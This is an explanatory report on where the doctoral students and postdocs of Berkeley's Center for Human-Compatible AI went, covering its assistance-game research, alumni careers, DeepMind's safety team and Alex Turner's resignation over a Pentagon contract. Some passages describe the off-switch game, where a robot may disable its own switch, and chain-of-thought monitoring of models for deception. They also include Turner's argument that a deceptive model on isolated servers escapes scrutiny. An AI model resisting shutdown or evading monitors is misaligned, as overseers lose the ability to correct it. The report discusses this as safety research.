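# Where the doctoral students and postdocs of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI went

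## The center and the people it trained

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, works on keeping AI systems beneficial to people and under human control. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, founded the center and directs it. It opened in August 2016, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy awarded it $5.6 million that month, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Its members include professors at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. The center's stated goal, in CHAI's *About*, is to reorient "the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". "Provably" means that it should be possible to prove a system will work, even in situations its designers did not expect.

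That goal put the center at odds with the way most researchers frame AI. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) called the usual framing the "standard model", in which a person fixes an objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. Russell had helped to teach this model through his textbook. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, he recalled that the first edition, in 1994, organized the whole field around agents that maximize some measure of performance. At the time, he overlooked the flaw that nobody can put everything that matters into one measure. Leaving something out does little harm in a chess program. Russell's main example of a harmful case is social media, where he argued in 2022 that feeds with the fixed objective of maximizing "engagement" had driven people toward extremes.

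The center wanted its alternative to become normal practice among AI researchers, so it sent most of its papers to selective mainstream conferences and tried to reach beyond a small circle of safety specialists. Russell also listed a general-audience book, a revised textbook, keynote talks and advice to governments as ways of spreading the idea. He did not include the center's graduates, although by 2022 some of them already held research jobs and professorships.

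### The assistance game

In the alternative, the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is uncertain what they prefer and treats what they do as evidence of their preferences. The formal version is an assistance game, a game in the game theorist's sense, whose two players are a person and a machine. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences, but the machine does not start out knowing those preferences.

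Suppose a passenger asks a driverless car to go to the airport. Under the standard model, the car's objective might be to arrive as soon as possible, even if the route makes the passenger sick or runs up a large toll. In an assistance game, the car treats the request as only the first piece of evidence about what the passenger wants. The passenger probably has a flight to catch, but the car can learn more from a wince at a hard corner or a "no" when it asks about the toll road. If the passenger reaches for the stop button, the car has a reason to let them press it, because that is also evidence about what they want.

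Switching a robot off was an early test of the idea. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, and his advisers described the general game in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). They followed it with the "off-switch game", in which a person wants to turn a robot off and the robot can disable its own switch. They found that a robot uncertain about the value of the possible outcomes is more likely to let the person turn it off. Russell later dropped the qualification, writing that machines solving an assistance game "allow themselves to be switched off". The weaker wording is safer because the deference depends on the uncertainty, and a machine that is sure it already knows the person's preferences learns nothing from the person's attempt to turn it off.

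The center has acknowledged other limits. The basic game has one person and one machine, while real systems act for many people whose wishes conflict, and among other machines that may not cooperate. In April 2022 Russell said the center was only in the first phase of turning the model into a practical framework.

The word "alignment" refers to the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Russell said in October 2026 that he had first used the term in 2014 and now regrets it, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian news site's account of an interview he gave to a technology publication. He objected that people take the term to mean building a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. The assistance game is instead a proposal for machines that behave acceptably without ever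 knowing exactly what people want.

### How people train there

CHAI awards no degrees, so prospective doctoral students apply to one of Berkeley's graduate programs. According to CHAI's *Work With Us*, the center cannot review applications and will discuss supervision only after Berkeley has admitted the applicant. Most of the center's students earn their doctorates in electrical engineering and computer science. Exceptions include Vael Gates, who earned a doctorate in neuroscience, advised by the psychologist Tom Griffiths, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who earned his in "Machine Ethics and Epistemology".

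Students are usually connected to the center through an adviser, and often they have two. The center's public roster, *Our People*, had entries for 20 current doctoral students on 6 September 2026. Eleven list Russell as an adviser, one lists only the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, and eight list no adviser. Five of Russell's eleven students have a second adviser. Only one of those second advisers, Anca Dragan, who works on human-robot interaction, is also a principal investigator, meaning a professor who leads research at the center and can supervise its doctoral students. The others come from elsewhere at Berkeley or are more loosely affiliated with the center. CHAI students are therefore quite often supervised jointly, and their ideas and contacts may owe as much to the other adviser's group.

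The students also share work with each other. Earlier solutions to the CIRL game assumed that the person and the robot were both perfectly rational and could coordinate in advance. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who came from control and robotics, worked on this weakness with Gates and Hadfield-Menell, under Dragan and Griffiths. They modeled the person as a teacher, who acts partly to instruct, and the robot as a listener that treats the person as imperfect but trying to teach. Their results suggested that this makes robots more competent collaborators. The project drew on a roboticist, a cognitive scientist and a computer scientist, a team that probably would not have formed inside a single Berkeley department.

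The center chooses its postdocs itself, and most earned their doctorates at other universities. CHAI asks for a doctorate in a technical field and a record of good published research, but tells candidates that they "need not have done previous work on the AI control problem". Fellowships last two years and can run to three. Fellows have considerable freedom over their topic, and some advise more junior students.

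The fellows are meant to work with Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, but in practice their mentor is mainly Russell. Five of the seven research fellows on the 2026 roster have him as mentor, supervisor or collaborator, and none has another professor at the center in that role. The center had postdocs before the current scheme. *Postdoc fellowships available at Berkeley* (Russell, 2021), an email to colleagues, advertised the research fellowships as new in June of that year, but Karthika Mohan had been a postdoc under Russell since 2017.

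The center also employs research scientists, who do some of the teaching. UC Berkeley's 2026 job advertisement *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists mentoring doctoral students among the duties.

The center is small. In April 2022 Russell counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, 5 staff and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them doctoral students. Russell (2023) reports in *Progress Report* that the center added three postdocs, four affiliates and two graduate students over the following year, while four students finished. The September 2026 roster has 10 faculty, 30 affiliates, 7 research fellows and the 20 doctoral students, so the number of affiliates has grown but the number of researchers in training has not.

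Those last figures are uncertain because the center does not keep every entry up to date. One professor's biography still lists her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming, and a student who began in the fall of 2021 is listed as a "second year". An entry marked "present" was current when the center last updated it, which may have been several years ago.

### Who counts as a trainee

The center uses labels such as "student" loosely, so any count of where people went needs stricter definitions. In the 2022 report, Russell wrote that six CHAI students had completed their doctorates and taken jobs, one of them at Oregon State University. But Mohan, who took the Oregon State job, had earned her doctorate at UCLA years earlier and was finishing a postdoc.

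In this report, a trainee is anyone the center has listed, on its roster or in a progress report, as one of its own doctoral students or postdocs. Someone the center lists under another heading also qualifies if one of its principal investigators supervised their doctorate at Berkeley. A trainee need not have finished the degree or spent all of it at the center.

The rule excludes staff, engineers, undergraduates and interns, some of whom belong in a full history of CHAI's influence. Andrew Critch, who helped to launch the center and became its first research scientist, is one of them. Another is Beth Barnes, who came with the first group of interns in 2017 and went on to work at OpenAI. But an internship can last one summer, and counting everyone who passed through would make the center look responsible for many careers it barely affected. Alex Turner, who was an intern while a doctoral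 student at Oregon State, counts only because he came back as a research fellow in 2022.

At least five of the center's doctoral alumni began their degrees before it existed, which makes it harder to decide whom to count. Hadfield-Menell started in 2013 and finished in 2020, so three of his seven years came before the center. He is still easy to include, because all three of his advisers (Russell, Abbeel and Dragan) were professors there. Rohin Shah started in 2014, working on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. According to CHAI, he moved to the center in the fourth year of his doctorate, after coming to believe that work on safe and aligned AI was important. He counts as well, but the center cannot be the whole explanation for that belief, since he held it before he moved.

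Dorsa Sadigh is a more marginal case. She began her doctorate in 2012 and finished in 2017, so she overlapped with the center for about a year, and CHAI lists no supervisor for her. She is included because the center lists her as a former doctoral student, though her final year at a brand-new center probably didn't shape her very much.

CHAI lists Dan Hendrycks as a doctoral student from 2018 to 2022, again without naming a supervisor. The 2022 progress report includes four of his papers, all co-authored with Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, who are Berkeley professors and affiliates of the center. None has a principal investigator as a co-author, though Critch is on one. Co-authorship does not prove supervision, but the pattern suggests that he did his day-to-day research with the affiliates. Hendrycks stays in the count, but his tie to the center is weaker than Hadfield-Menell's, and any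 claim that CHAI trained him should be qualified accordingly.

Abbeel advised Olivia Watkins jointly with Trevor Darrell, who is not on the center's roster. She still counts as trained by the center because one adviser from it is enough, and a stricter test would also exclude several of Russell's current students. Pulkit Verma does not count. He was an "affiliated" graduate student, but he earned his doctorate at Arizona State University under a professor who is himself only an affiliate.

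A few people are not listed where one would expect. Scott Emmons appears among the affiliates, most of whom are professors, but he counts as someone the center trained because Russell advised his Berkeley doctorate. Andrea Bajcsy is missing from the alumni list, though Russell named her as a recent graduate in 2023. Lawrence Chan is on the alumni list, although his entry still describes him as pursuing the doctorate.

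The rule excludes four of the 22 people on the alumni list: one former director of partnerships, two research engineers and one undergraduate. The remaining 18 are 15 former doctoral students and three former postdocs. Adding Emmons and Bajcsy brings the number to 20. Two more people qualify but are still listed among the center's current researchers: Justin Svegliato, who arrived as a postdoc and became a research scientist, and Paria Rashidinejad, whom Russell reported as a graduate in 2023 and who is now listed as a fellow.

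The weakness of this rule is that it lets the center decide who counts as its own. A research center has more reason to keep a successful former student on its website than to track down one who left quietly. That bias doesn't explain every omission, since Bajcsy is successful and is also missing from the list. The figure of 20 is best read as the number of former trainees the center has publicly claimed, and the true number is probably somewhat higher.

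## Where they went, in numbers

Of the 22 former trainees of the center whose latest posts are on record, 11 work for companies, five are professors, five work at nonprofits and one runs his own company. Eight of those 11 work for Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

These figures differ from the center's own. The alumni list on CHAI's September 2026 roster includes 18 trainees, seven of whom are at companies. The other three categories are the same size as in the fuller count. Including Scott Emmons, who works at Google DeepMind and whom CHAI lists as an affiliate, eight of 19 are at companies.

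Three more people have left, although CHAI still lists them as current. Hanlin Zhu and Niklas Lauffer both began doctorates in 2021 with Russell as one of two advisers. A showcase of 2026 graduates from BAIR (2026), the Berkeley AI research lab that houses the center, lists Zhu as going to OpenAI and Lauffer to Google DeepMind. Justin Svegliato appears to have joined Microsoft in July 2024. Adding these three raises the company share from 42% to 50%. Since Emmons and these three all went to companies, the center's alumni list probably understates how many trainees do so.

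The table has one row for each former trainee, roughly in order of departure. A dash under "First job" means CHAI has published no job earlier than the latest one. The last column gives the date of the source for the latest job. "Sept 2026" means CHAI still listed the job then, though the person may have moved on. Andrea Bajcsy has a row but is not among the 22, because she is not on the alumni list and so has no job listed there.

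| Trainee | Role and years at the center | First job | Latest post found | Source date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Doctoral student, 2012–2017 | – | Assistant professor, Stanford | Sept 2026 |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Doctoral student, 2013–2018 | Research scientist, Waymo | Assistant professor, Princeton | Sept 2026 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student, 2013–2020 | Assistant professor, MIT | Assistant professor, MIT | Sept 2026 |
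| Rohin Shah | Doctoral student, 2014–2020 | Research scientist, DeepMind | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Sept 2026 |
| Thanard Kurutach | Doctoral student, 2016–2020 | Researcher, Cruise | Research scientist, Cruise | Sept 2026 |
| Karthika Mohan | Postdoc, 2017–2021 | Assistant professor, Oregon State | Assistant professor, Oregon State | Sept 2026 |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Doctoral student, 2015–2021 | Postdoc, Cornell Tech | Chief executive, Hortus AI | Sept 2026 |
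| Vael Gates | Doctoral student, 2016–2021 | Postdoc, Stanford | Head of community, FAR AI | Sept 2026 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Doctoral student, 2018–2022 | – | Director, Center for AI Safety | Sept 2026 |
| Smitha Milli | Doctoral student, 2017–2022 | Postdoc | Research scientist, Meta | Sept 2026 |
| Lawrence Chan | Doctoral student, to 2023 | Redwood Research | Technical staff, METR | Sept 2026 |
| Adam Gleave | Doctoral student, 2017–2023 | – | Founder, FAR AI | Sept 2026 |
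| Michael Dennis | Doctoral student, 2016–2023 | – | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Sept 2026 |
| Alex Turner | Postdoc, 2022–2023 | – | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Sept 2026 |
| Erdem Biyik | Postdoc, 2022–2023 | Assistant professor, University of Southern California | Assistant professor, University of Southern California | Sept 2026 |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Doctoral student, finished by 2023 | – | None listed | 2023 |
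| Olivia Watkins | Doctoral student, 2019–2024 | – | Technical staff, OpenAI | Sept 2026 |
| Sam Toyer | Doctoral student, 2018–2024 | – | Technical staff, OpenAI | Sept 2026 |
| Justin Svegliato | Postdoc, then research scientist, to 2024 | Research scientist at the center | Senior research scientist, Microsoft | July 2024 |
| Daniel Filan | Doctoral student, years not given | – | Research manager, MATS | Sept 2026 |
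| Scott Emmons | Doctoral student, years not given | – | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Sept 2026 |
| Hanlin Zhu | Doctoral student, 2021–2026 | Technical staff, OpenAI | Technical staff, OpenAI | 2026 |
| Niklas Lauffer | Doctoral student, 2021–2026 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | 2026 |

### How far to trust the entries

Where an entry's job title and biography conflict, the table uses the title, because CHAI seems to update titles more often. Gilbert's title is chief executive of Hortus AI, but his biography still describes him as joining Cornell Tech "this fall", meaning the fall of 2021. Filan's title is research manager at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, but his biography still describes him as a doctoral student.

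Some job titles may also be out of date. Kurutach's is from the job he took at Cruise, a driverless-car company, when he finished his doctorate, and there is no sign that anyone has checked it since. Turner's title at Google DeepMind is undated. If both have since left company jobs, the number working at companies would fall from 11 of 22 to nine.

The list of current students is a bigger problem, because some of the people on it have probably left. Fourteen of the 20 doctoral students listed began between 2019 and 2022. The 13 doctoral alumni with start and end dates on the roster spent between four and seven years at the center, most often five. By September 2026, Rachel Freedman and Arnaud Fickinger, who began in 2019, had reached seven years, and five students who began in 2020 had reached six.

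But students who started early have not necessarily finished. Aly Lidayan, one of the five who began in 2020, was still a doctoral student in February 2026, according to Lidayan's website, and expected to finish that year. Of the 14, only Zhu and Lauffer have a confirmed next job.

### First jobs and later ones

The center used to announce its graduates' first jobs as they took them. It reported in one notice that Shah was going to DeepMind, Hadfield-Menell to MIT and Fisac to Princeton. CHAI (2021) announced that Gilbert was starting a postdoc at Cornell Tech and Gates one at Stanford. The center also congratulated Mohan on her post at Oregon State and Kurutach on his at Cruise.

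Six of these jobs reappear in the 2022 progress report, where Russell listed the destinations of six "students" as DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford, Oregon State and Cruise. Five of the six were doctoral students, who had taken two company jobs, two postdocs and one professorship. The sixth, Mohan, was a postdoc at the center, and including Mohan brings the number who went to universities to four, which makes the center look mainly like a training ground for academics.

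Neither of those two postdoc positions led to a lasting university job. By September 2026, CHAI listed Gates at FAR AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, and Gilbert at Hortus AI. Two of the six people were still at universities, down from four in 2022.

Fisac moved in the opposite direction, from industry to academia. He finished in 2018 and worked at Waymo, another driverless-car company, before becoming a professor at Princeton. CHAI's notice gives his start date there as summer 2020, and Russell's report gives July 2021. With either date, he counts under industry by first job and under universities by latest post.

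For people who left recently, the first job is often the only one to count. Watkins and Toyer left in 2024, and the center lists no job for either before OpenAI. They and Svegliato, Zhu and Lauffer are the five trainees known to have left in 2024 or later, and all five went to companies. Of the seven with known posts who left in 2022 or 2023, three are at companies, three are at nonprofits and one is a professor.

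### Earlier and later leavers

Of the 22, eight left in 2017–2021 and 14 in 2022–2026. The roster gives no departure date for Filan or Emmons, but they belong in the later group because Russell did not include either among those who had finished by the end of 2021.

| Latest post | Alumni list alone | Corrected total | Left 2017–2021 | Left 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 7 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
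| Professor | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Own company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 8 | 14 |

Half of the earlier group are professors, compared with one in 14 of the later group. The share working at companies rose from a quarter to nearly two thirds.

Time may explain part of this. People can become professors after a postdoc or a few years in industry, as Fisac did, and someone who joined OpenAI in 2024 could still become one. But time does not explain the whole change, because first jobs changed too. At least four of the earlier eight went straight to a university: Hadfield-Menell and Mohan as professors, Gates and Gilbert as postdocs. In the later group, only Biyik and Milli are known to have done so.

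Chance might explain the difference between the two groups. If the five professorships had fallen at random among the 22 people, at least four would have landed in the earlier group about 4% of the time. That is fairly unlikely, but the estimate depends on very few people. Bajcsy belongs in the later group, and if she holds a professorship, the figure rises to about 8%. The result also depends on using 2021 as the dividing year, and nothing in particular happened at the center that year to justify the choice. The shift away from professorships is probably real, but its size is unknown.

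Former postdocs may also be more likely than former doctoral students to become professors. Two of the four former postdocs are professors and the other two work for companies, while three of the 18 former doctoral students are professors. That would be unsurprising, since a postdoc is a common step toward a faculty job, but four postdocs are too few to confirm it.

### Compared with other Berkeley graduates

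A move toward companies would be weak evidence about the center if everyone with a new AI doctorate was making the same move. The people who graduated alongside Zhu and Lauffer can serve as a comparison, because they come from the same university and entered the same job market, but most of them had nothing to do with the center.

BAIR's 2026 showcase has 37 graduates. Leaving out Zhu and Lauffer, 21 of the other 35 gave a next step:

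- 14 were joining companies or working with them, among them Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and the chipmaker AMD.
- Four had university posts: one professorship, two postdocs and a fellowship.
- One had both a job at Amazon and a faculty post at the University of Chicago.
- Two were building something of their own.

So 67% of them are at companies. The closest match at the center is the 11 people in the later group who did doctorates there, leaving out its three former postdocs. Seven of them, or 64%, are at companies. On this evidence, the center's recent doctoral students go into industry about as often as other AI students at Berkeley do.

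The two groups differ in how many went to nonprofits. Four of the center's 11 work at one (Hendrycks, Gleave, Chan and Filan), while none of the 21 other graduates said they were going to one. Correspondingly, none of the 11 is a professor or a postdoc, although Bajcsy's post could change that.

The two groups are not perfectly comparable. The showcase records the plans of people graduating in a single year, while the center's figures give the latest posts of people who left during a five-year period. Fourteen of the 35 showcase graduates had not named a next step, and ten of those were looking for work as research scientists, so the share going to companies could well rise. Many in the showcase work on robotics, computer vision or medicine, where there may be few research nonprofits to join. One lab's graduates also cannot represent everyone who finishes an AI doctorate in North America.

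Readers also can't infer much about a person's work from the kind of employer. Zhu and Lauffer both count as company hires, but in the showcase Zhu describes his research as improving the reasoning of large language models, while Lauffer describes his as AI safety and reinforcement learning.

One person changes a share by about 4.5 percentage points in the full group of 22, and by seven in the later group. The students whose whereabouts are unclear could change the results more. Apart from Zhu and Lauffer, 12 of the doctoral students on the roster began between 2019 and 2022. The company share would be 68% if all 12 had left for companies and 32% if all had left for something else. The true figure is very likely in between, since some of them are probably still at Berkeley and the most recent leavers have mostly chosen companies. "About half" fairly describes the people who can be traced,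 but it could easily be wrong by ten points or more for everyone the center trained.

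## Research jobs at AI companies

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has hired more of the center's trainees than any other company. Rohin Shah helps lead its safety work. Alex Turner did safety research there for two and a half years, then resigned in June 2026 over Google's contract with the Pentagon. CHAI still listed him as a DeepMind researcher that September. Excluding him lowers the number of former trainees known to be at companies from 11 of 22 to ten.

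### Rohin Shah and DeepMind's safety team

Shah moved to the center after three years of work on program synthesis. Dragan, Abbeel and Russell advised him there. He worked on systems that learn to assist a person without knowing at the start what the person wants, the problem the assistance game describes. He also looked for ways to specify good behavior without a reward function, the numerical score that a system learns to raise by trial and error.

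As a student he started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of new work on alignment. CHAI's roster gives it more than 600 subscribers, though that figure is probably old. The field was small, so the newsletter may have reached a good share of the people in it.

DeepMind hired Shah as a research scientist in 2020. He still had that title in September 2026, on the team that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. His role was larger than the title suggests, since by February 2025 he was one of four leaders of the AGI Safety & Alignment Team. The others were Allan Dafoe, Dave Orr and Shah's former adviser Anca Dragan, who had joined DeepMind from Berkeley, where she was a professor at the center. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the team's executive sponsor.

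DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. The present one grew out of two earlier groups, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, and looks for technical ways to prevent severe harm. In early 2025 it had two branches:

- AGI Alignment did the longer-range research. Its subjects included amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from the computations inside it.
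- Frontier Safety developed and applied Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for detecting dangerous capabilities in its models and deciding what precautions they need.

The framework gives a small team influence over a very large company. Shah argued in 2025 that Google could not have published it without agreement from many people outside the team, and that those people would have ignored the team if the company did not take AGI safety seriously. He was recruiting at the time, so he had a reason to present the company favorably. Anyone can read the framework, but it is much harder to judge from outside how far it constrains Google when a precaution is expensive.

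Researchers on the team mostly choose their own projects, but they have to find collaborators and persuade Shah that the project could plausibly reduce the risk. Frontier Safety assigns people to tasks somewhat more often. Shah guessed that his views drove about half of the team's priorities, through a mixture of formal authority, persuasion and deference, though he called the number made up. Even if the true share is a third, one of the center's graduates has had a lot of influence over what a leading company's safety researchers study.

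He used that influence to favor what he called "roofshots" over attempts at a breakthrough. By this he meant fairly obvious work that somebody has to foresee and do well. He had once thought the team should take on whatever seemed most important. By 2025 he wanted it to concentrate on research that DeepMind would eventually build into its own systems, or that outsiders could not do because it required enormous computing power, access to the inner workings of the best models, or confidential knowledge. When someone on the team had an important idea that fit neither category, he was more likely to suggest pursuing it with people outside the company.

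The team set itself six goals for 2025, and Shah expected it to meet four or five. One was to publish a plan for AGI safety, which it did that year. Another was to show that debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, could beat strong alternatives on a realistic task. The team also wanted better tests of whether a model can reason about its own situation and act stealthily.

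Monitoring was the largest new area of work. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and a person or a second model can check it for signs of deception. The team wanted to know when that check might stop working, since the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer. None of the six goals concerned how a machine could learn a person's preferences, the subject of Shah's doctorate.

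### The center's other hires at DeepMind

Apart from Shah and Turner, DeepMind has hired Michael Dennis, Scott Emmons and, in 2026, Niklas Lauffer. CHAI lists Dennis as a researcher and Emmons as a research scientist, but doesn't name either one's team. Dennis came to the center from theoretical computer science and worked on generating training environments automatically. That work could make an agent's behavior more predictable in unfamiliar environments, but it could also just make the agent more capable. Dennis's and Emmons's job titles don't show whether their work at DeepMind is meant to improve safety or capabilities. Lauffer describes his research as partly about safety.

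Turner told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he found LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the dangers of AI, while searching for Harry Potter fan fiction in 2016. He came across the idea of superintelligence there in late 2017, and early the next year he changed the subject of his doctorate at Oregon State to AI safety. After his internships and fellowship at the center, he joined DeepMind's Scalable Alignment group.

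Shapira credits Turner with helping to pioneer steering vectors. Researchers add these chosen patterns of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs, which pushes the model toward or away from a kind of behavior without retraining it. This research requires access to the model's internals.

### Turner's resignation

Turner (2026) writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that in January 2026 he was angry that Homeland Security officers had shot two people dead, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. He began by looking for a way to make Google stop these sales, not by fighting a weapons contract.

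The campaign changed in February, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, one of Google's competitors, had a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon gave it a few days to drop those limits or be labeled a "supply chain risk." Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, as Fortune (2026) reported. Turner expected Google to give in unless someone inside the company forced it to hold out.

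Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because its AI work depended on a few people who were hard to replace. So he focused on one of them, Jeff Dean, who was Google's chief scientist and co-led its Gemini models. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner posted a message about Anthropic in an internal DeepMind channel, noted which colleagues reacted with a heart, and approached them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to act.

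Turner also recruited signatures for an amicus brief, a court filing by outsiders, supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Eighteen DeepMind employees signed, eight of whom he had recruited. Dean also signed after Turner contacted him, publicly breaking with Google's silence.

Turner wanted Dean to have something specific to demand, so he took vacation days to write a 25-page proposal. It would have let the military use Google's AI for purposes such as missile defense, but not for targeting without human control or mass profiling. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business. It could delay a contract by at most ten days. Google's leaders could overrule its advice, but an annual report to the company's AI staff would list the cases where they did.

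Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that he lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Turner offered to fly to London to answer questions, but got no reply.

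Turner had also looked for help outside Google. In February he attended a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris. He first asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, for a public statement, but Bengio's office declined. He then went to Russell, the head of his old research center and chair of the association's steering committee. Turner says Russell agreed to try to get the association to make a statement, and told the audience that the Pentagon was running an "extortion racket". Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director and the association's interim executive director, promised to poll the members. The association held no poll and made no statement. This is only Turner's account, and he acknowledges that Russell had promised to act before the deadline only if time permitted.

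Google signed the Pentagon deal in late April, a day after more than 580 employees urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. The deal covers "any lawful government purpose". Its guardrails against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight are advisory, and the government can ask for changes to the safety settings. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company* reports that Google has no right to veto lawful decisions about how the military uses the system.

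Turner left in June and published his essay on 15 July. He gave the contract as his reason and wrote that he "couldn't stay at Google in good conscience" after it. In February he had begun to think about leaving, partly because he might do better safety work elsewhere, and he believes he would have stayed only a few more months without the contract.

Google has answered Turner only briefly. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to his ideas, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. In May, Google had said it remained committed to the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This statement matches the advisory wording in the contract but doesn't address Turner's complaint that the wording is not binding.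 Google also hasn't explained why, if it was receptive to his proposal, the evaluation Hassabis asked for never reached him.

### How much leverage a safety researcher has

Turner did not win any binding terms in the final contract, but the campaign had some effect. He quotes a New York Times report from March that the amicus brief had added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on Google, since the company might later back out of a deal. He takes this as evidence that he made the Pentagon more hesitant, which seems fair, although the officials were also thinking of a military contract that Google had dropped in 2018.

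Any leverage Turner had came from Dean's position, and his own standing as a safety researcher seems to have mattered little. Turner's premise about star researchers is plausible. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes companies placing "extraordinary value" on a tiny number of people who can direct AI research and attract others to it. But nobody outside Google knows whether Dean ever threatened to leave. Turner infers that he didn't, because the contract would otherwise have been stricter, but this inference is weak because Pichai could have refused Dean too. Dean left Google by early August, and Turner added a note to his essay praising him for leaving, while acknowledging that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon.

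Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms even if Google had adopted them. He argues that Google could then have walked away, and that a second large company resisting alongside Anthropic might have encouraged others to do the same. By early May, however, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. If Google had refused, it would have lost the contract, and the Pentagon would still have had plenty of suppliers.

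The Next Web also reported that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review. So people inside Google could stop a military project, at least when it was plainly a weapon and a formal review had the power to block it. Turner had no such procedure to use. DeepMind's safety team helps set the rules for dangerous capabilities in Google's models, but nothing suggests that it can veto a sale.

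The sale may still affect the team's work. Turner argues that any credible case that an advanced Google model is safe would rely heavily on reading its chain of thought, which requires trained people with access to the text. He guesses that the military runs Gemini on isolated servers that send nothing back to Google. If he is right, Google's researchers cannot monitor the model there, and a deceptive model would face less scrutiny where it could do unusual damage. The argument depends on how the Pentagon has set up the system, which is secret, and on whether the military trains its own monitors, as Turner hopes it will.

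His case also fits a broader decline in what Google's staff can achieve by protesting. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and several resigned. Google abandoned the work. In 2026 about 600 signed, roughly 0.3% of a workforce of nearly 195,000. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that layoffs across the industry, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. In May DeepMind staff turned to unionization to regain some of it, and one researcher hoped for a say in ethics reviews or even a seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

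Other people resigned over Google's military work, though the known cases were not safety researchers. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of the Android platform, called his departure "unavoidable", according to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, left in October over contracts with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In August, Fortune (2026) listed the fight with staff over defense work, delayed models and the loss of prominent researchers among the reasons for DeepMind's difficult year.

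People also disagree about whether a worried researcher should stay. According to Turner, Hassabis distrusts formal oversight boards because they might fail in a crisis, and prefers to have responsible people take part in the company's decisions. Turner replies that those people face the same pressure as a board, and also have shares and friends in the company. He adds that each time people stay after their employer crosses a limit they had stated, their next pledge is worth less, until their pledges are worth nothing. But researchers who leave give up any influence they had over the models themselves, which may be considerable for Shah's team.

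The Pentagon contract was nearly the hardest issue on which Turner could have tried to influence his employer. It lay outside his job, the customer was the American government, and a competitor had just suffered badly for refusing. A safety researcher who wants to delay a model release or add a test may have much more success. Still, the case suggests that expertise alone has little influence when a company's commercial and political interests favor the opposite decision.

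### OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Cruise

Sam Toyer has the clearest safety job outside DeepMind. In September 2026, CHAI listed him as a member of technical staff on OpenAI's model safety team. As an undergraduate in Australia, he worked on subjects including tracking human poses in video and serving satellite data on the web. At Berkeley, where Russell advised him, he worked on agents that infer what their owners want and act on it.

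Olivia Watkins has the same title, member of technical staff, at OpenAI, but CHAI does not name her team. The title covers both researchers and engineers, so readers can infer little about her work from it. Her doctoral research was on better ways for people to supervise and guide AI agents as the agents learn. A company could use this research to make its products safer or to make them work, and these aims often overlap.

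Smitha Milli went to FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, where CHAI lists them in the AI & Society group in New York. Milli studies systems that respond to people and change them, and has measured the effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm. They also design objectives meant to make such systems more beneficial to society. This work is close to Russell's example of feeds that maximize engagement, and Milli now does it at a company that runs some of the world's largest feeds. However, the study CHAI mentions examined a competitor's product, and a research group's findings do not automatically change what Meta shows its users.

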